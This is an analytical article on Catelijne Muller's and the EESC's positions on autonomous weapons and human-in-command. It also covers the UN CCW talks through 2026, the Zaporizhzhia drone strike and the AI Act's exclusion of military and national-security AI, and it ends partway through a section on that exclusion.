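# Catelijne Muller on autonomous weapons and military AI

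## What did Muller's 2017 opinion ask for on autonomous weapons?

Catelijne Muller is a Dutch former lawyer who works on the regulation of artificial intelligence. She leads ALLAI, a Dutch organisation for responsible AI, and belonged to the High-Level Expert Group on AI, 52 experts appointed by the European Commission in 2018. She was also a member of the Workers' Group of the European Economic and Social Committee (EESC), an EU advisory body. By June 2018 she chaired the EESC's permanent study group on AI, according to Agence Europe's *EESC says EU has something to say on artificial intelligence* (2018). The EESC says she wrote its 2017 opinion on AI and was rapporteur (the member who drafts an opinion) on the EU's proposed AI Act.

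The 2017 opinion is best known for "human-in-command", Muller's principle that people keep control of machines at all times and decide if, when and how AI is used. In three short paragraphs on war, the committee also backed a call to ban autonomous weapon systems, which, once activated, select and attack targets without further human intervention. Muller drafted the opinion, but the committee adopted it, so the position on weapons is the committee's. Her statements in her own name are a different kind of evidence of her views, as are the publications of the expert group, where she was one of 52 members.

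### The committee and its opinions

The EESC's members come from employers' organisations, trade unions and other civil society groups. EU institutions consult the committee on many draft laws, and it can also issue "own-initiative opinions" on subjects nobody has asked it about. The 2017 text on AI is one of these. Neither kind of opinion is binding, so the Commission, the Parliament and the member states can draw on it or ignore it.

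One of the committee's specialised sections votes on a rapporteur's draft before the full plenary does, and members can propose changes at both stages. The committee decided to write this opinion in September 2016, and its section for the single market, production and consumption approved a text on 4 May 2017. The plenary adopted the opinion on 31 May, as the EESC's *Artificial Intelligence* (2017) page records. The EU's Official Journal published it on 31 August.

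The plenary adopted the opinion by 159 votes to 3, with 14 abstentions, or about 90% in favour, according to the Polish edition of the Official Journal (EESC, *Sztuczna inteligencja*, 2017). This is weak evidence of support for the requests about war, because members voted once on the whole opinion and only three of its 69 numbered paragraphs make such requests. The opinion also covers jobs, privacy, education, liability, fake news and superintelligence, and a member who disliked the idea of a weapons ban could well have voted yes for the sake of the other 66 paragraphs. War doesn't seem to have been the main point of dispute either. Robohub (2017), previewing the debate, expected conflicting views above all on whether robots should have legal personality, which the opinion opposes.

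### The weapons and the talks in 2017

A drone is an autonomous weapon if it patrols an area and strikes whatever its sensors match to a target profile, but not if a remote pilot picks the target and fires. Human Rights Watch (2024) distinguishes autonomous weapons by their use of lethal force "based solely on sensor processing, without human intervention". UN documents usually call these weapons lethal autonomous weapon systems, or LAWS, and campaigners call them killer robots.

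The definition of autonomous weapons was less settled in 2017 than that suggests. In a statement to the UN that October, the Campaign to Stop Killer Robots (2017) described them as future weapons that would select and fire on targets "without meaningful human control". That phrase, which many states have since adopted, refers to the human judgement that must govern each use of force. A weapon can meet one definition but not the other. A ship's gun that automatically shoots down incoming missiles picks its targets from sensor data, yet a crew that has switched it on for a few minutes in open sea arguably still has meaningful control of it. Whether a ban covers such a gun depends on which definition the drafters choose. The EESC's paragraphs on weapons contain no definition.

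States discussed autonomous weapons under the UN Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), a treaty with separate protocols on particular weapons such as landmines and blinding lasers. They had held informal talks there since 2014, most recently in April 2016. In December 2016 they agreed to open formal talks, and by the summer of 2017 nineteen states had called for an outright ban, according to CORDIS's *Tech experts call for outright ban on autonomous lethal weapons*. The same article reports that 116 leaders of robotics and AI companies, including Elon Musk, asked the UN in an open letter to ban the development and use of such weapons. The new group of governmental experts first met on 13–17 November 2017, according to Wareham's *Report on Activities* (2018).

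When the EESC voted in May, formal talks were scheduled but had not begun. The nineteen states were a small minority of the UN's membership, and the open letter had not yet been published. The EESC took a side fairly early for an EU body that usually deals with the single market.

### The weapons paragraphs

Muller probably drafted in Dutch, so the best guide to what she meant is the Dutch text that the section approved on 4 May, the EESC's *Kunstmatige intelligentie* (2017). The account below paraphrases that text and compares it with the Polish text of the adopted opinion.

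In the last of the opinion's recommendations (paragraph 1.14), the committee supports the call by Human Rights Watch and others for a ban on autonomous weapon systems. It also welcomes the consultation the UN had announced, and says the consultation should cover the uses of AI in cyber warfare too.

Paragraph 3.39, under the heading of warfare, discusses the same subject as 1.14 at more length. The committee welcomes the decision by the CCW's member states to bring experts together in 2017 and repeats its support for the call. It adds a point that is not in 1.14, that such a ban must be seriously examined and considered. It then says this would still not be enough to deal with what AI makes possible in war and conflict, and asks again for cyber warfare to be on the UN's agenda.

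In the single sentence of paragraph 3.40, the committee wrote that AI must be kept out of the hands of people or regimes that aim to use it for terrorist activities. It proposed no means of doing this, such as export controls or limits on publishing research, and left the point out of its recommendations.

"Supports" is stronger than "must be seriously examined", because someone who wants a ban examined may still decide against it. The two are consistent if the committee backs the campaign's call and wants the states meeting at the UN, which alone can enact a ban, to consider it seriously. The second sentence would then be addressed to diplomats and would not weaken the first. But the two sentences could just as well be a compromise between members who wanted a ban and members who wanted to keep the question open.

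Both sentences appear in the section's text of 4 May and in the text the EESC adopted on 31 May, so the softer one was not a late concession at the plenary. The two texts don't show whether it was in Muller's first draft or was added before 4 May. The committee can fairly be described as supporting the call for a ban while treating the ban itself, in the longer passage, as something still to be examined. Busy readers of such opinions tend to read only the recommendations, where they will find the support but not the qualification.

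The Polish version also differs from the Dutch on what the ban would cover. The Dutch refers to a ban on autonomous weapon systems, while the Polish refers to a ban on their *use*. A ban on use alone would leave states free to develop, build and stockpile the weapons, all of which the Chemical Weapons Convention, for instance, outlaws for chemical weapons. The difference probably matters less here because the committee endorsed someone else's call for a ban instead of drafting its own, and the campaign that Human Rights Watch coordinated wanted to outlaw development and production as well as use.

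The Polish translation also mistranslates the sentence about a ban not being enough. It reads as though dealing properly with AI in war were insufficient, which makes little sense in context. In the Dutch, it is clearly the measures just described that are insufficient, and the UN should also look at cyber warfare.

That request was the committee's own, and it went well beyond the campaign's programme. The CCW covers physical weapons, one type at a time. An AI system used to break into a power grid or a hospital network has no warhead and may never select a "target" in the sense used in the autonomous weapons debate. The committee did not explain how a conventional weapons treaty could cover such attacks, but it seems to have recognised that a ban limited to weapons that fire on people would leave out a good deal of military AI.

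The opinion also gave no reasons for wanting a ban. One of the campaign's reasons resembles an argument elsewhere in the opinion. Human Rights Watch (2025) describes a gap in accountability, because it is hard to hold operators criminally liable for the unpredictable actions of a machine they cannot understand, and hard to hold programmers and developers liable under civil law. In paragraph 3.33, the EESC rejects legal personality for robots on similar grounds. It argues that liability law makes manufacturers careful, and that this effect can vanish once the risk moves from the maker to the machine. This view of liability for defective products gave the committee an obvious reason to worry about weapons that choose their own targets, but it did not make that connection, and it would be wrong to credit Muller with making it in this text.

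One other paragraph, 3.32, touches on military technology. In it, the committee asks for a quick review of the 39 EU legal and policy instruments that the European Parliament's technology assessment office thought AI might affect. Those instruments fall into six areas, one of which is dual-use systems, meaning technology with both civilian and military applications. The committee added nothing specific about dual-use systems.

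### Muller's own words, and the expert group's

The EESC's press release on the opinion, *Artificial Intelligence*, has "human-in-command" in its headline and lists warfare among 11 areas of concern, but it doesn't mention that the committee had backed a ban. Muller's quoted remarks there are about people keeping control over machines and the use of AI in daily life. A year later, ahead of a summit on European AI strategy, Agence Europe reported that she urged Europeans to compete and not sit back while the United States and China led the field. Neither set of remarks is about weapons, so neither is a personal endorsement of the ban. The 2017 paragraphs come closest to one, though she wrote them for a committee.

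The European Parliament took up the subject before the expert group did. On 12 September 2018 it called for a ban on lethal autonomous weapons by 566 votes to 47, with 73 abstentions. Agence Europe's *European Parliament defends ban on autonomous weapons systems* reports that six political groups, from the centre-right EPP to the left-wing GUE/NGL, backed the resolution, which defined the weapons as lacking human control over "critical functions such as target selection and engagement". This vote is a clearer measure of support for the ban than the EESC's vote, because the resolution dealt only with these weapons.

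The group's *Ethics Guidelines for Trustworthy AI*, published in April 2019, list lethal autonomous weapons among critical concerns about AI. The group warned of an uncontrollable arms race and of military situations in which people give up almost all control, and it supported the Parliament's 2018 resolution. Its position is clear enough, though it relied on someone else's text, much as the EESC had relied on Human Rights Watch. The passage is weaker evidence of Muller's views than the opinion, because she was a member of the group and did not publicly take responsibility for the passage as a rapporteur does for a draft.

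### Where the ban stands

In 2021, the Parliament again called for an EU strategy against these weapons and a ban on "killer robots", this time in a wider resolution on AI and international law. According to *The EU and emerging technologies*, the EU's diplomats in Geneva did not want to go as far as the Parliament, and in 2023 and 2024 they told the UN expert group that human beings must make the decisions on the use of force and exert control over weapons. States can accept that standard for using weapons without agreeing to a ban.

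The campaign has also changed its request. The coalition, now called Stop Killer Robots, asks for a treaty to "prohibit and regulate" autonomous weapons, in the words of Human Rights Watch, by banning some systems and setting rules for others. The EESC endorsed an earlier, simpler call in 2017, and that endorsement does not automatically extend to the newer proposal.

In 2023 the UN Secretary-General, António Guterres, and the president of the International Committee of the Red Cross jointly asked states to negotiate a legally binding instrument on autonomous weapons by 2026, a call that Stop Killer Robots (2024) described as a landmark. The two organisations renewed their appeal in August 2026 and warned that the world was "dangerously close to crossing a moral red line", according to The Irish Times' *UN and Red Cross call for urgent rules on autonomous weapons* (2026). TechRadar's *UN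 Secretary General says 'Killer Robots' must be stopped* reports that Guterres had also called the weapons "morally repugnant" at the first Global Dialogue on AI Governance, in Geneva, and asked for them to be prohibited under international law.

Meanwhile, the CCW's expert group had been working since 2023 under a mandate to formulate elements of an instrument "without prejudging its nature", which left open whether the instrument would be legally binding. The mandate covers only lethal autonomous weapons, so it excludes cyber warfare, which the EESC wanted included in the same talks. The Netherlands chaired the group and kept revising a draft known as the rolling text. In September 2025 Brazil told the group on behalf of 42 countries that this draft was a sufficient basis for negotiations. A year later more than 70 states held that view, according to Automated Decision Research's *Over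 70 states now support elements work at CCW GGE* (2026). On 5 September 2026 nearly 130 countries agreed on a text that defines the weapons, which Geo News' *UN agrees text on lethal autonomous weapons* (2026) called a first step towards talks on a possible treaty.

The CCW's Seventh Review Conference, held in Geneva in November 2026, had to decide on those talks. Early in the week, a clear majority of states backed a proposal to negotiate a legally binding protocol by 2028. But the CCW works by consensus, so in practice every state has a veto. Løvold (2026), in *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons*, describes how the wording changed through the last night. The "protocol" became an "instrument" with binding and non-binding elements. At about two in the morning, states were considering a text to "negotiate" an instrument "including prohibitions and restrictions". Russia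 reportedly objected to both phrases, and by half past three both were gone. On Saturday 21 November, the conference agreed to "elaborate, by consensus, an instrument".

The Swiss foreign ministry, whose ambassador chaired the conference, welcomed the mandate to begin drafting as a significant step forward, while Stop Killer Robots called the result the lowest common denominator. *Geneva talks on autonomous weapons end with minimal consensus* (Ziegler, 2026) reports both reactions. It also explains the campaigners' frustration, reporting that nearly 100 countries had wanted negotiations on a binding ban and that the United States was among those opposed to such a mandate. Løvold favours a treaty and writes as an advocate, but his account of the wording supports the campaigners' view. The conference dropped the reference to prohibitions and left the legal force of the future instrument open,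 and Russia or the United States can still block a binding text at any later CCW meeting. Guterres's 2026 target is passing without a treaty. Løvold advises governments that want one to pursue it outside the CCW.

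## Does keeping humans in command require a ban?

The 2017 opinion gave no reasons for a ban on autonomous weapons, but its principle that people must stay in command of machines could supply one. Neither Muller nor the committee argued in 2017 that the principle rules out weapons that pick their own targets. Whether it does depends on what "command" means. The principle supports a ban if command means control over the weapon until it strikes, but most autonomous weapons would satisfy it if command only means that a person decided to use the weapon.

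### Two ideas in one phrase

Muller explained human-in-command in the EESC's press release on the opinion. She wanted an approach in which "people retain control over these machines at all times", and added that humans should also be in command of "if, when and how AI is used". The first idea is about whether someone can steer or stop a machine that is already running. The second is about the earlier choice of whether to give a machine a task at all. Her examples of such tasks were jobs, care and medical decisions.

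People can have a free choice about AI without having control over it, and vice versa. A city council might vote for traffic lights that nobody can override, freely choosing to give up control. A hospital might have a doctor supervise every step of a diagnostic system that no patient or nurse had a say in buying.

The opinion is mostly about the first idea. The EESC used the English phrase "human-in-command" in four paragraphs. Paragraphs 1.6 and 3.42 repeat the formula about people keeping control at all times, and 3.42 comes just after a mention of kill switches for superintelligent systems. Paragraphs 3.25 and 3.27 say that people who work alongside AI should keep enough autonomy and control. The EESC's position paper *Artificial Intelligence for Europe* (2019) also discusses these human-machine teams. None of the four paragraphs mentions society's choice of if, when and how. Paragraph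 3.12 comes closest, where the committee wanted to settle which decisions AI may and may not take, and when a human should or must step in. The main source for the second half of the principle is therefore Muller's own statement to the press.

She went further in June 2018 in remarks about AI in general, although the evidence is a short news report that mostly paraphrases her. According to Agence Europe, she wanted the EU's texts to include two legal concepts. The first was that the degree of risk should determine who decides, with a human making high-risk decisions, possibly with a machine's help. The second was "in command", which here meant, more narrowly than in 2017, that a machine could make a decision only if a human could explain the reasons for it. She also called criminal liability for machines absurd and said that "there will always be a natural person to pursue".

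### In the loop, on the loop and in command

Debates about weapons usually label systems by what the human does during an attack, and "human-in-command" has no settled place among those labels. A weapon with a human in the loop cannot attack until someone approves the target, while one with a human on the loop attacks by itself as someone watches and can call off the attack.

In April 2019, the European Commission's High-Level Expert Group defined all three terms for AI in general in its *Ethics guidelines for trustworthy AI*. Human-in-the-loop means that a human can intervene in every decision cycle of the system. The group thought this was often neither possible nor desirable. Human-on-the-loop means that humans can intervene while the system is being designed and can monitor it in operation. Human-in-command means that humans can oversee the system's overall activity, including its economic,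 social, legal and ethical effects, and can decide when and how to use it in a particular situation. This can include deciding not to use it, setting how much discretion humans keep, or ensuring that they can override it.

This definition is the group's, not Muller's own, and it differs from her 2017 statement in ways that matter for weapons. It omits "at all times". Command *can* now include the power to override the machine, whereas the 2017 statement put continuous control first. The choice of if, when and how remains, but it has shifted from society as a whole towards whoever is operating the system at the time. An army could adopt the 2019 definition without changing much. The group evidently did not think the definition resolved the problem of autonomous weapons, because it listed them as a critical concern in the same document.

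### From the principle to a ban

The opinion has human-in-command in paragraph 1.6 and the ban in 1.14, and the committee did not derive one from the other. The two arguments below are reconstructions, and only some of their steps come from Muller or the committee. The first starts from control:

1. People must keep control over machines at all times. (Muller said this in 2017, and the committee recommended it.)
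2. An autonomous weapon, once activated, selects and attacks targets without further human intervention. (The usual definition.)
3. If nobody intervenes between activation and attack, nobody controls the weapon during that time. (Reconstruction.)
4. So every use of such a weapon breaks the principle, and states should ban it. (Reconstruction.)

The third step is the weak one. Someone who doesn't intervene may still be able to, and a weapon with a working abort button is autonomous by the definition in step 2 while arguably remaining under control. A stricter reading of "control" would close this gap, but it would also condemn a car that brakes for a pedestrian before the driver has noticed her, and it is hard to believe that Muller wanted to outlaw that. The argument needs some reason to treat killing differently from braking. Her remarks about risk come closer to providing one:

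1. People decide if, when and how to use AI, including which tasks they hand over. (Muller, 2017.)
2. Where the risk is high, a human should take the decision, perhaps with a machine's help. (Muller, 2018, in a reporter's paraphrase.)
3. Choosing whom or what to attack is a high-risk decision. (Reconstruction, though few would dispute it.)
4. An autonomous weapon takes that decision itself, so states should ban it. (Reconstruction.)

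This is the better argument, but it depends almost entirely on step 2, which Muller presented in 2018 as a separate concept from "in command". Step 1 alone cannot produce a ban, because a country that votes to field autonomous weapons has exercised its choice just as much as one that votes to outlaw them. The EESC's *Regulation on artificial intelligence*, which summarises the committee's 2021 position, later joined the two ideas by invoking human-in-command when it asked for certain decisions to remain "the prerogative of humans". An opponent of a ban can still accept steps 1 to 3 and say that the high-risk decision is the launch, which a human makes.

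Her remark about liability gives little support to a ban. If there will always be a natural person to hold liable, the accountability gap that worries Human Rights Watch does not exist, and one of the main arguments for a ban fails. Perhaps Muller meant that the law *should* always hold a person liable. That would support a ban only if courts could find nobody it was fair to blame, but it seems reasonable to blame a commander who launches a weapon without knowing what it will hit.

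### A munition with 30 minutes to search

Suppose a commander believes an enemy radar truck is hiding somewhere in an area of 10 by 10 kilometres. She launches a munition that circles over the area for up to 30 minutes, compares its camera images with stored images of radar trucks, and dives at the first match. The munition has no radio link. She has chosen the area, the time limit and the kind of target, but she doesn't know which vehicle the munition will hit, when it will hit, or what will be nearby. A bus travelling at 40 km/h covers 20 kilometres in half an hour, so it could be well outside the area at launch and parked beside the radar truck when the munition dives.

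The munition is an autonomous weapon by the usual definition. It would still be one if the commander had live video and an abort button, provided that it didn't wait for her approval. The other standards give different results for the two versions:

| Standard | No radio link | Live video and abort button |
|---|---|---|
| Human-in-the-loop | Fails | Fails |
| Human-on-the-loop | Fails | Passes, if she has time to react |
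| Human-in-command (expert group, 2019) | Passes on a loose reading | Passes |
| Control at all times (Muller, 2017) | Fails | Arguably passes |
| If, when and how (Muller, 2017) | Passes if society has allowed such weapons | Same |
| Humans take high-risk decisions (Muller, 2018) | Passes only if the launch is the decision | Same |
| Meaningful human control | Doubtful; depends on the area, the time limit and who is nearby | More plausible |

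On a loose reading, the commander was "in command" because she decided whether to use the munition, when to launch it and how to set it up. But the same is true of practically any weapon that somebody has to launch, so on this reading human-in-command rules out almost nothing.

Some people in the arms industry defend a similar view. Digital Watch's *Pre 10*, a summary of a conference session on these weapons, reports that Benjamin Tallis of Helsing, a German defence company, compared using them to the way commanders have always given subordinates bounded tasks. The comparison is partly right, since a commander who sends out a patrol to find and destroy a radar doesn't choose the truck either. But a soldier on that patrol can notice the bus, refuse an unlawful order and stand trial afterwards, and so shares responsibility in a way the munition doesn't.

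A standard can avoid the loose reading by naming what the human must control. According to Agence Europe, the European Parliament's 2018 resolution singled out target selection and engagement. Muller's 2017 formula refers only to control over "machines".

### The Zaporizhzhia strike

The same questions have arisen over a real weapon. Kramer (2026), in *A drone killed three Ukrainians. It was guided entirely by AI*, reported for The New York Times that a small Russian drone flew at a petrol station in the Ukrainian city of Zaporizhzhia on 6 July 2026, hit a wall and exploded, killing a 19-year-old student, Tetiana Bubynets, and two other people. Ukrainian experts and officers said human operators had programmed the drone to fly to that station and that, once close, it chose its exact target on its own, most likely the propane tanks. Kateryna Bondar of the Center for Strategic and International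 Studies, a Washington think tank, said this would be the first documented case of a Russian drone with such a system killing civilians.

The evidence for autonomy is fairly good, but most of it comes from one side in the war. Investigators found small Nvidia computers and no antennas in drones of this type. Ukrainian officials said the computer from this attack was unencrypted and held terrain images for navigation and code showing what kinds of object the drone would attack. Meduza's *NYT* (2026), which summarizes the investigation, adds that the drone flew in a group of about six, none of which was transmitting radio signals. It also notes that the wreckage of the fatal drone does not appear in the Times article. The reporters photographed the computers in two other drones, and Nvidia confirmed that they were its Jetson Orin model, which costs a few hundred dollars. That confirms the hardware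 but not what the software did. Other coverage, such as *Fully autonomous Russian drone kills three Ukrainians* (Ruberry, 2026), credits the Times, so it isn't independent confirmation.

If the Ukrainian account is right, humans chose the site and the drone chose which part of it to hit. Whether the drone "selected its target" then depends on what the target was. If it was the petrol station, a human selected it and the drone only aimed, but if it was a propane tank, the drone selected it. This drone had less autonomy than the munition with 100 square kilometres to search, and a treaty would have to be quite precise to make clear whether it banned such a drone.

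The strike is good evidence that these weapons are already in use, but weaker evidence that autonomy killed the three people. The drone crashed on its way in, as piloted drones also do, and humans sent it to a petrol station. On the loose reading, the operators were in command. There are also natural persons to hold responsible, because somebody programmed the destination. But the drone had no antenna, so nobody could call it off once people were in its path. A pilot watching through the camera might or might not have turned it away, but Muller's "at all times" would have required that someone be able to.

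### Objections to a ban

The objection closest to Muller's principle is that states can require human control without banning anything. Human Rights Watch responded in a 2018 statement at the CCW that, for the Campaign to Stop Killer Robots, a requirement of meaningful human control and a ban are "two sides of the same coin", as long as the control is truly meaningful. If a human must choose the target of every attack, no weapon may choose targets, which amounts to a ban. But the two are not equivalent if a human can have meaningful control over an attack without choosing the individual target, as the crew of a ship's anti-missile gun arguably does. The commander in the example might also have such control if the area were an uninhabited desert.

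Many states, like the campaign, now prefer a two-tier approach that bans some autonomous weapons and regulates the rest. Kowalczewska (2024), in *Human oversight and risk-based approach to artificial intelligence*, associates this approach with EU member states and compares it to the AI Act, which also bans some uses of AI and requires human oversight of others. The International Committee of the Red Cross has argued since 2021 for banning autonomous weapons that target people or have unpredictable effects, and for limiting the others by type of target, duration and area. Under rules like these, the radar-hunting munition might be legal over the desert but not over a town, and a version that targeted people would be illegal everywhere. The two-tier approach seems to fit human-in-command most naturally, because it bans the weapons that nobody can adequately control and sets conditions on the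 others.

Another objection is that armies need autonomy where the enemy jams radio links. A remotely piloted drone may become useless once it loses its signal, and Kramer reports that drone pilots in Ukraine have themselves become prime targets. The demand is not new. The European Student Think Tank's *Towards Comprehensive Regulation* (2025) quotes a 2021 report by UN experts on Libya, who described the Turkish Kargu-2 as programmed to attack "without requiring data connectivity between the operator and the munition". (That describes what the weapon could do, and does not establish that it killed anyone while operating this way.)

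Armies can get much of the military value of autonomy without letting the machine select the target. Kramer describes "last mile" systems, which both Russia and Ukraine were already using, in which a pilot picks the target and software takes over for the final approach, so jamming near the target matters much less. Some drones also trail a fibre-optic cable, which radio jamming doesn't affect. Neither helps much if the pilot loses contact long before the target comes into view, and for those attacks a ban would put armies at a disadvantage. More than 160 states accepted a disadvantage of this kind when they joined the 1997 treaty against anti-personnel mines, although several of Russia's neighbours moved to leave it in 2025 because they wanted the mines back. A ban on autonomous weapons would face the same pressure from any country that felt threatened.

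Supporters of the technology also argue that it could spare civilians. Kramer reports that some experts think states should eventually *require* AI in weapons, because shells and unguided bombs cannot detect what is below them. This argument is plausible when the comparison is with unguided artillery. It is weaker as a case for autonomy, because a weapon could use the same recognition software to break off an attack that a human had ordered, and very few supporters of human control would object to that. The benefit also depends on what the software can recognise, since a drone that is good at finding propane tanks may be unable to tell whether someone is standing next to them.

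The objection that a ban would do too little is harder to answer. Armies also use AI targeting aids, software that sifts surveillance data and recommends targets. Because a human approves each attack, these systems are not autonomous weapons, and a ban on full autonomy would not cover them. But an officer who approves a recommendation every 20 seconds can hardly be checking the evidence for each. The magazine +972 reported in 2024 that Israeli officers had sometimes spent about 20 seconds on each target recommended by a system called Lavender. The Israeli army denied using AI to identify terrorists. If the report is accurate, these officers had less real control, despite being in the loop, than a commander who spends a morning deciding whether to send one autonomous munition over an empty stretch of desert.

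Formal oversight rules do not easily solve this. Kowalczewska explains that, for high-risk civilian systems, the AI Act requires overseers who understand the system, can override it and stay alert to automation bias, the tendency to trust a machine's output too readily. She also reports the criticism that such rules focus on procedure and give little guidance on whether the oversight works. Muller's 2018 condition, that a human must be able to explain the machine's reasons, would be more demanding here than a ban. An officer who cannot say why the software put a particular man on the list would fail it, no matter how many steps he had to complete before the strike. Applying the condition to targeting software is also a reconstruction of her view, but it follows more directly from what she said than the ban does.

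## What has Muller said about leaving military AI out of the AI Act?

There is no known statement by Muller about leaving military AI out of the AI Act. In September 2022, while the Act was still under negotiation, she argued against leaving out national security. Article 2(3) of the Act excludes AI systems used exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes, so an EU country's army that used targeting software such as Lavender would not have to follow the Act's rules on human oversight.

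National security and the military entered the text of the AI Act at different times, and an argument against excluding one isn't automatically an argument against excluding the other. They are easy to confuse because the final Act deals with both in one sentence.

### How the exclusion grew

The European Commission's draft of April 2021 left out AI systems "developed or used exclusively for military purposes" but made no exception for national security. Slovenia proposed one in November 2021, when it chaired the Council, where member states' governments negotiate EU laws. By December 2022 the Council also wanted to exclude defence, apply the exclusions to private companies as well as state bodies, and drop the word "exclusively".

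The European Center for Not-for-Profit Law (ECNL, 2022) pointed out that the EU treaties seem to treat "military" and "defence" as different things. If so, adding "defence" to "military" widens the exclusion.

The final wording dates from the last stage of the negotiations with the Parliament, according to the legal site Verfassungsblog. The Act does not apply to AI systems "where and in so far" as an organisation of any type markets, puts into service or uses them exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes. This restored the word "exclusively", but the Council got most of what it wanted. *Blind Spots in AI Governance* (Kulueva, 2025) also quotes a less noticed sentence, which exempts systems that are not on the EU market if people in the EU use only their output, and only for the same purposes. An EU army could therefore take target recommendations from a model running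 in the United States without bringing that model under the Act.

The legislators gave their reasons in Recital 24 of the EU AI Act, one of the explanatory passages that precede the binding articles. For military, defence and national security uses, they relied on Article 4(2) of the Treaty on European Union, which makes national security the sole responsibility of each member state. They added that defence policy is subject to public international law, which they considered the more appropriate framework for AI in the use of lethal force. For national security, they also cited the operational needs of security work and the national rules that already govern it.

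International law is the weaker of the two reasons for leaving military AI out of the Act. International humanitarian law requires EU armies to distinguish civilians from combatants and to review new weapons before using them. But it has no rules specific to AI, and the states in the CCW have only just agreed to start drafting an instrument on autonomous weapons. Finabel (2026), which works on cooperation between European land forces, found no binding legislation on AI in conflict in the EU or internationally, and argued that the EU has a duty to regulate military AI effectively.

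### One model, several uses

The exclusion depends on what a system is used for, so the Act can cover one use of the same software and not another. Suppose a company trains a model to recognise objects in aerial photographs, and a highways agency uses it to look for cracks in bridges. The Act applies because this use is civilian, but it may require little, since its heavy duties are reserved for high-risk systems and a tool that flags cracks for an engineer to check might not be one.

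The company then adapts the model for an army, which uses the new version only to find vehicles to attack. The Act does not cover this version, even though a private company built it and sold it at a profit. The company does not have to provide the documentation, data checks or human oversight that the Act requires for high-risk civilian systems. If it had sold a single version for both bridges and targeting, it would have had to make that version comply with the Act, but the army's use would still not have been covered.

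A few years later the army passes its version to the border police, who use it to spot people crossing at night. Border control is not a military purpose, so the Act applies from then on. Under Recital 24, whoever puts a military system to a civilian or policing use must make sure it complies. Systems that detect people for border control are on the Act's high-risk list, so the border police would have a lot of work to do. They didn't build the model, and the army may have classified the pictures used to train it, which would make it hard to show that the data were good enough.

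The government can also take the system back out of the AI Act by treating crossings organised by a hostile neighbour as a threat to national security and claiming the exclusion for the border operation. The model, the cameras and the officers would all be the same as before. The military part of the exclusion at least involves an army, but a government can invoke national security for a wide range of work that police forces and private contractors do.

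### The committee's 2021 opinion

Muller was rapporteur for the EESC's opinion on the proposed Act, which the plenary adopted on 22 September 2021 by 225 votes to 3, with 6 abstentions. As in 2017, members voted on the whole text. The opinion, published in German as *KI-Verordnung* (2021), does not mention the military exclusion, weapons or defence. It could not have dealt with the national security exclusion, which the Slovenian presidency proposed two months after the vote, but the military exclusion was already in the Commission's draft.

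In paragraph 3.1 the committee welcomed the Act's objective and scope, but it probably did not mean to approve everything the Commission had left out. It liked the focus on health, safety and fundamental rights, and the fact that the Act would also cover AI developed outside the EU and used or having effects inside it. It also strongly recommended widening the scope to include "legacy" systems, meaning those already in use when the Act took effect, because it feared that operators would rush risky systems into service to avoid the new rules. It wanted to add the AI components of the EU's large databases for borders, policing and justice as well.

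The committee objected to other gaps in the Act, including some in the field of security, but not to this one. That is slight evidence that its members could accept the military exclusion. They may also have seen weapons as a matter for the UN, to which the committee had referred the issue in 2017, or nobody may have raised the point in a debate about a law for the single market.

The passage closest to the weapons debate is the committee's request, in the name of human-in-command, to reserve certain decisions to humans, particularly in fields such as justice, law enforcement, social services, healthcare, housing, financial services, employment and education. The words "such as" leave the list open, so the absence of defence doesn't show that the committee was content for machines to make military decisions. But the committee wanted this rule in the AI Act, which was not going to apply to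 armies, so the rule would not have covered a military decision to fire a missile.

This request almost certainly came from Muller. She and Virginia Dignum, a professor who co-founded ALLAI with her, made the same request in their analysis of the proposal, ALLAI's *Draft AI Act*, with the same eight fields and nearly the same words. They also asked for legacy systems to be included. ALLAI's summary of that analysis contains nothing about military AI.

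### Muller's answer to the Bundestag

A year later Muller did comment on one part of what became Article 2(3). The German Bundestag's digital affairs committee had invited her to a 26 September 2022 hearing on the Act and sent its experts 18 questions. Muller and Schöppl (2022) answered them in writing the day before the hearing, in *AIA Q&A*. Noah Schöppl is a co-author, but Muller alone signed the introduction and the answers use "I", so they are good evidence of her own views.

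When asked about the German government's wish to put the rules on AI for security agencies outside the main text of the Act, Muller replied, "I advise against this." Her first objection was that national security had no agreed definition. The EU's data protection authorities had once asked the EU institutions to settle on one, but as far as she knew there still wasn't one.

She assumed that the government was relying on Article 4(2) of the Treaty on European Union. She answered that the Act was "a broad product regulation" to protect health, safety and fundamental rights, and did not regulate national security. She argued that the treaties already divided powers between the EU and its members, and that governments could not change that division by excluding a subject from a regulation. Such an exclusion might leave each state to decide alone whether to regulate AI in this area, and could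 conflict with the duty of sincere cooperation in Article 4(3), which obliges member states not to jeopardise the EU's objectives.

Finally, she argued that the same reasoning would justify excluding national security from any EU law with even a remote connection to it. Her examples were the rules on cybersecurity, critical infrastructure, chemicals and motor vehicles.

Her point about definitions is good, though somewhat overstated. In 2020 the EU's Court of Justice had described national security as protecting the essential functions of the state and the fundamental interests of society, for instance against terrorism, but that description is still broad enough for a government to stretch. Her argument about powers is weaker, because member states may generally legislate on the single market wherever the EU has not, so the EU can leave a subject to them without changing the treaties.

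Her examples also indicate that defence exclusions were more normal than she suggested. REACH, the EU's regulation on chemicals, lets member states exempt particular substances where defence requires it. In December 2022 the EU adopted the new cybersecurity directive she had cited as a proposal, with an exclusion for public bodies that work in national security or defence. REACH does show that legislators can write a narrower exclusion, which a government has to justify case by case.

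None of this shows what she thought about armies, because the question was about security agencies and her answer was about national security. She criticised several other gaps in the same document, including the special treatment of aviation, vehicles, ships and railways, and proposals to exempt research, writing that AI "does not tend to 'stay' in the lab". She did not mention the exclusion of military systems, which had been in the draft for 17 months. The omission is weak evidence of her views, since she was answering set questions and none of them was about armies.

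At the hearing, Muller opened with the Dutch childcare benefits scandal, in which the authorities wrongly treated tens of thousands of people as potential fraudsters after an AI system had flagged them. The speaker just before her was Angela Müller of AlgorithmWatch, a German organisation that studies automated decisions. According to the Bundestag's *Wortprotokoll der 17. Sitzung* (2022), Angela Müller also opposed leaving national security out of the Act, arguing that a law meant to protect people must cover every system that affects their fundamental rights. The two women are easy to confuse in searches and second-hand accounts, but this argument was Angela Müller's.

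In a summary of its papers on the Act, *AIA in-depth*, ALLAI wrote that "multiple (proposed) exclusions" made the Act's protection less effective and that legislators should reconsider them. The summary doesn't list these exclusions. Muller's answers to the Bundestag include several it could be referring to that have nothing to do with the military, so the sentence cannot be treated as a statement by her about weapons.

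### The dispute over the exclusion

The best legal argument for excluding military AI is that the EU has little power to regulate it. The treaties rule out legislation under the common foreign and security policy, which includes defence, and the AI Act rests mainly on the EU's power to regulate the single market. It would be a stretch to use that power to regulate when a commander may launch a drone.

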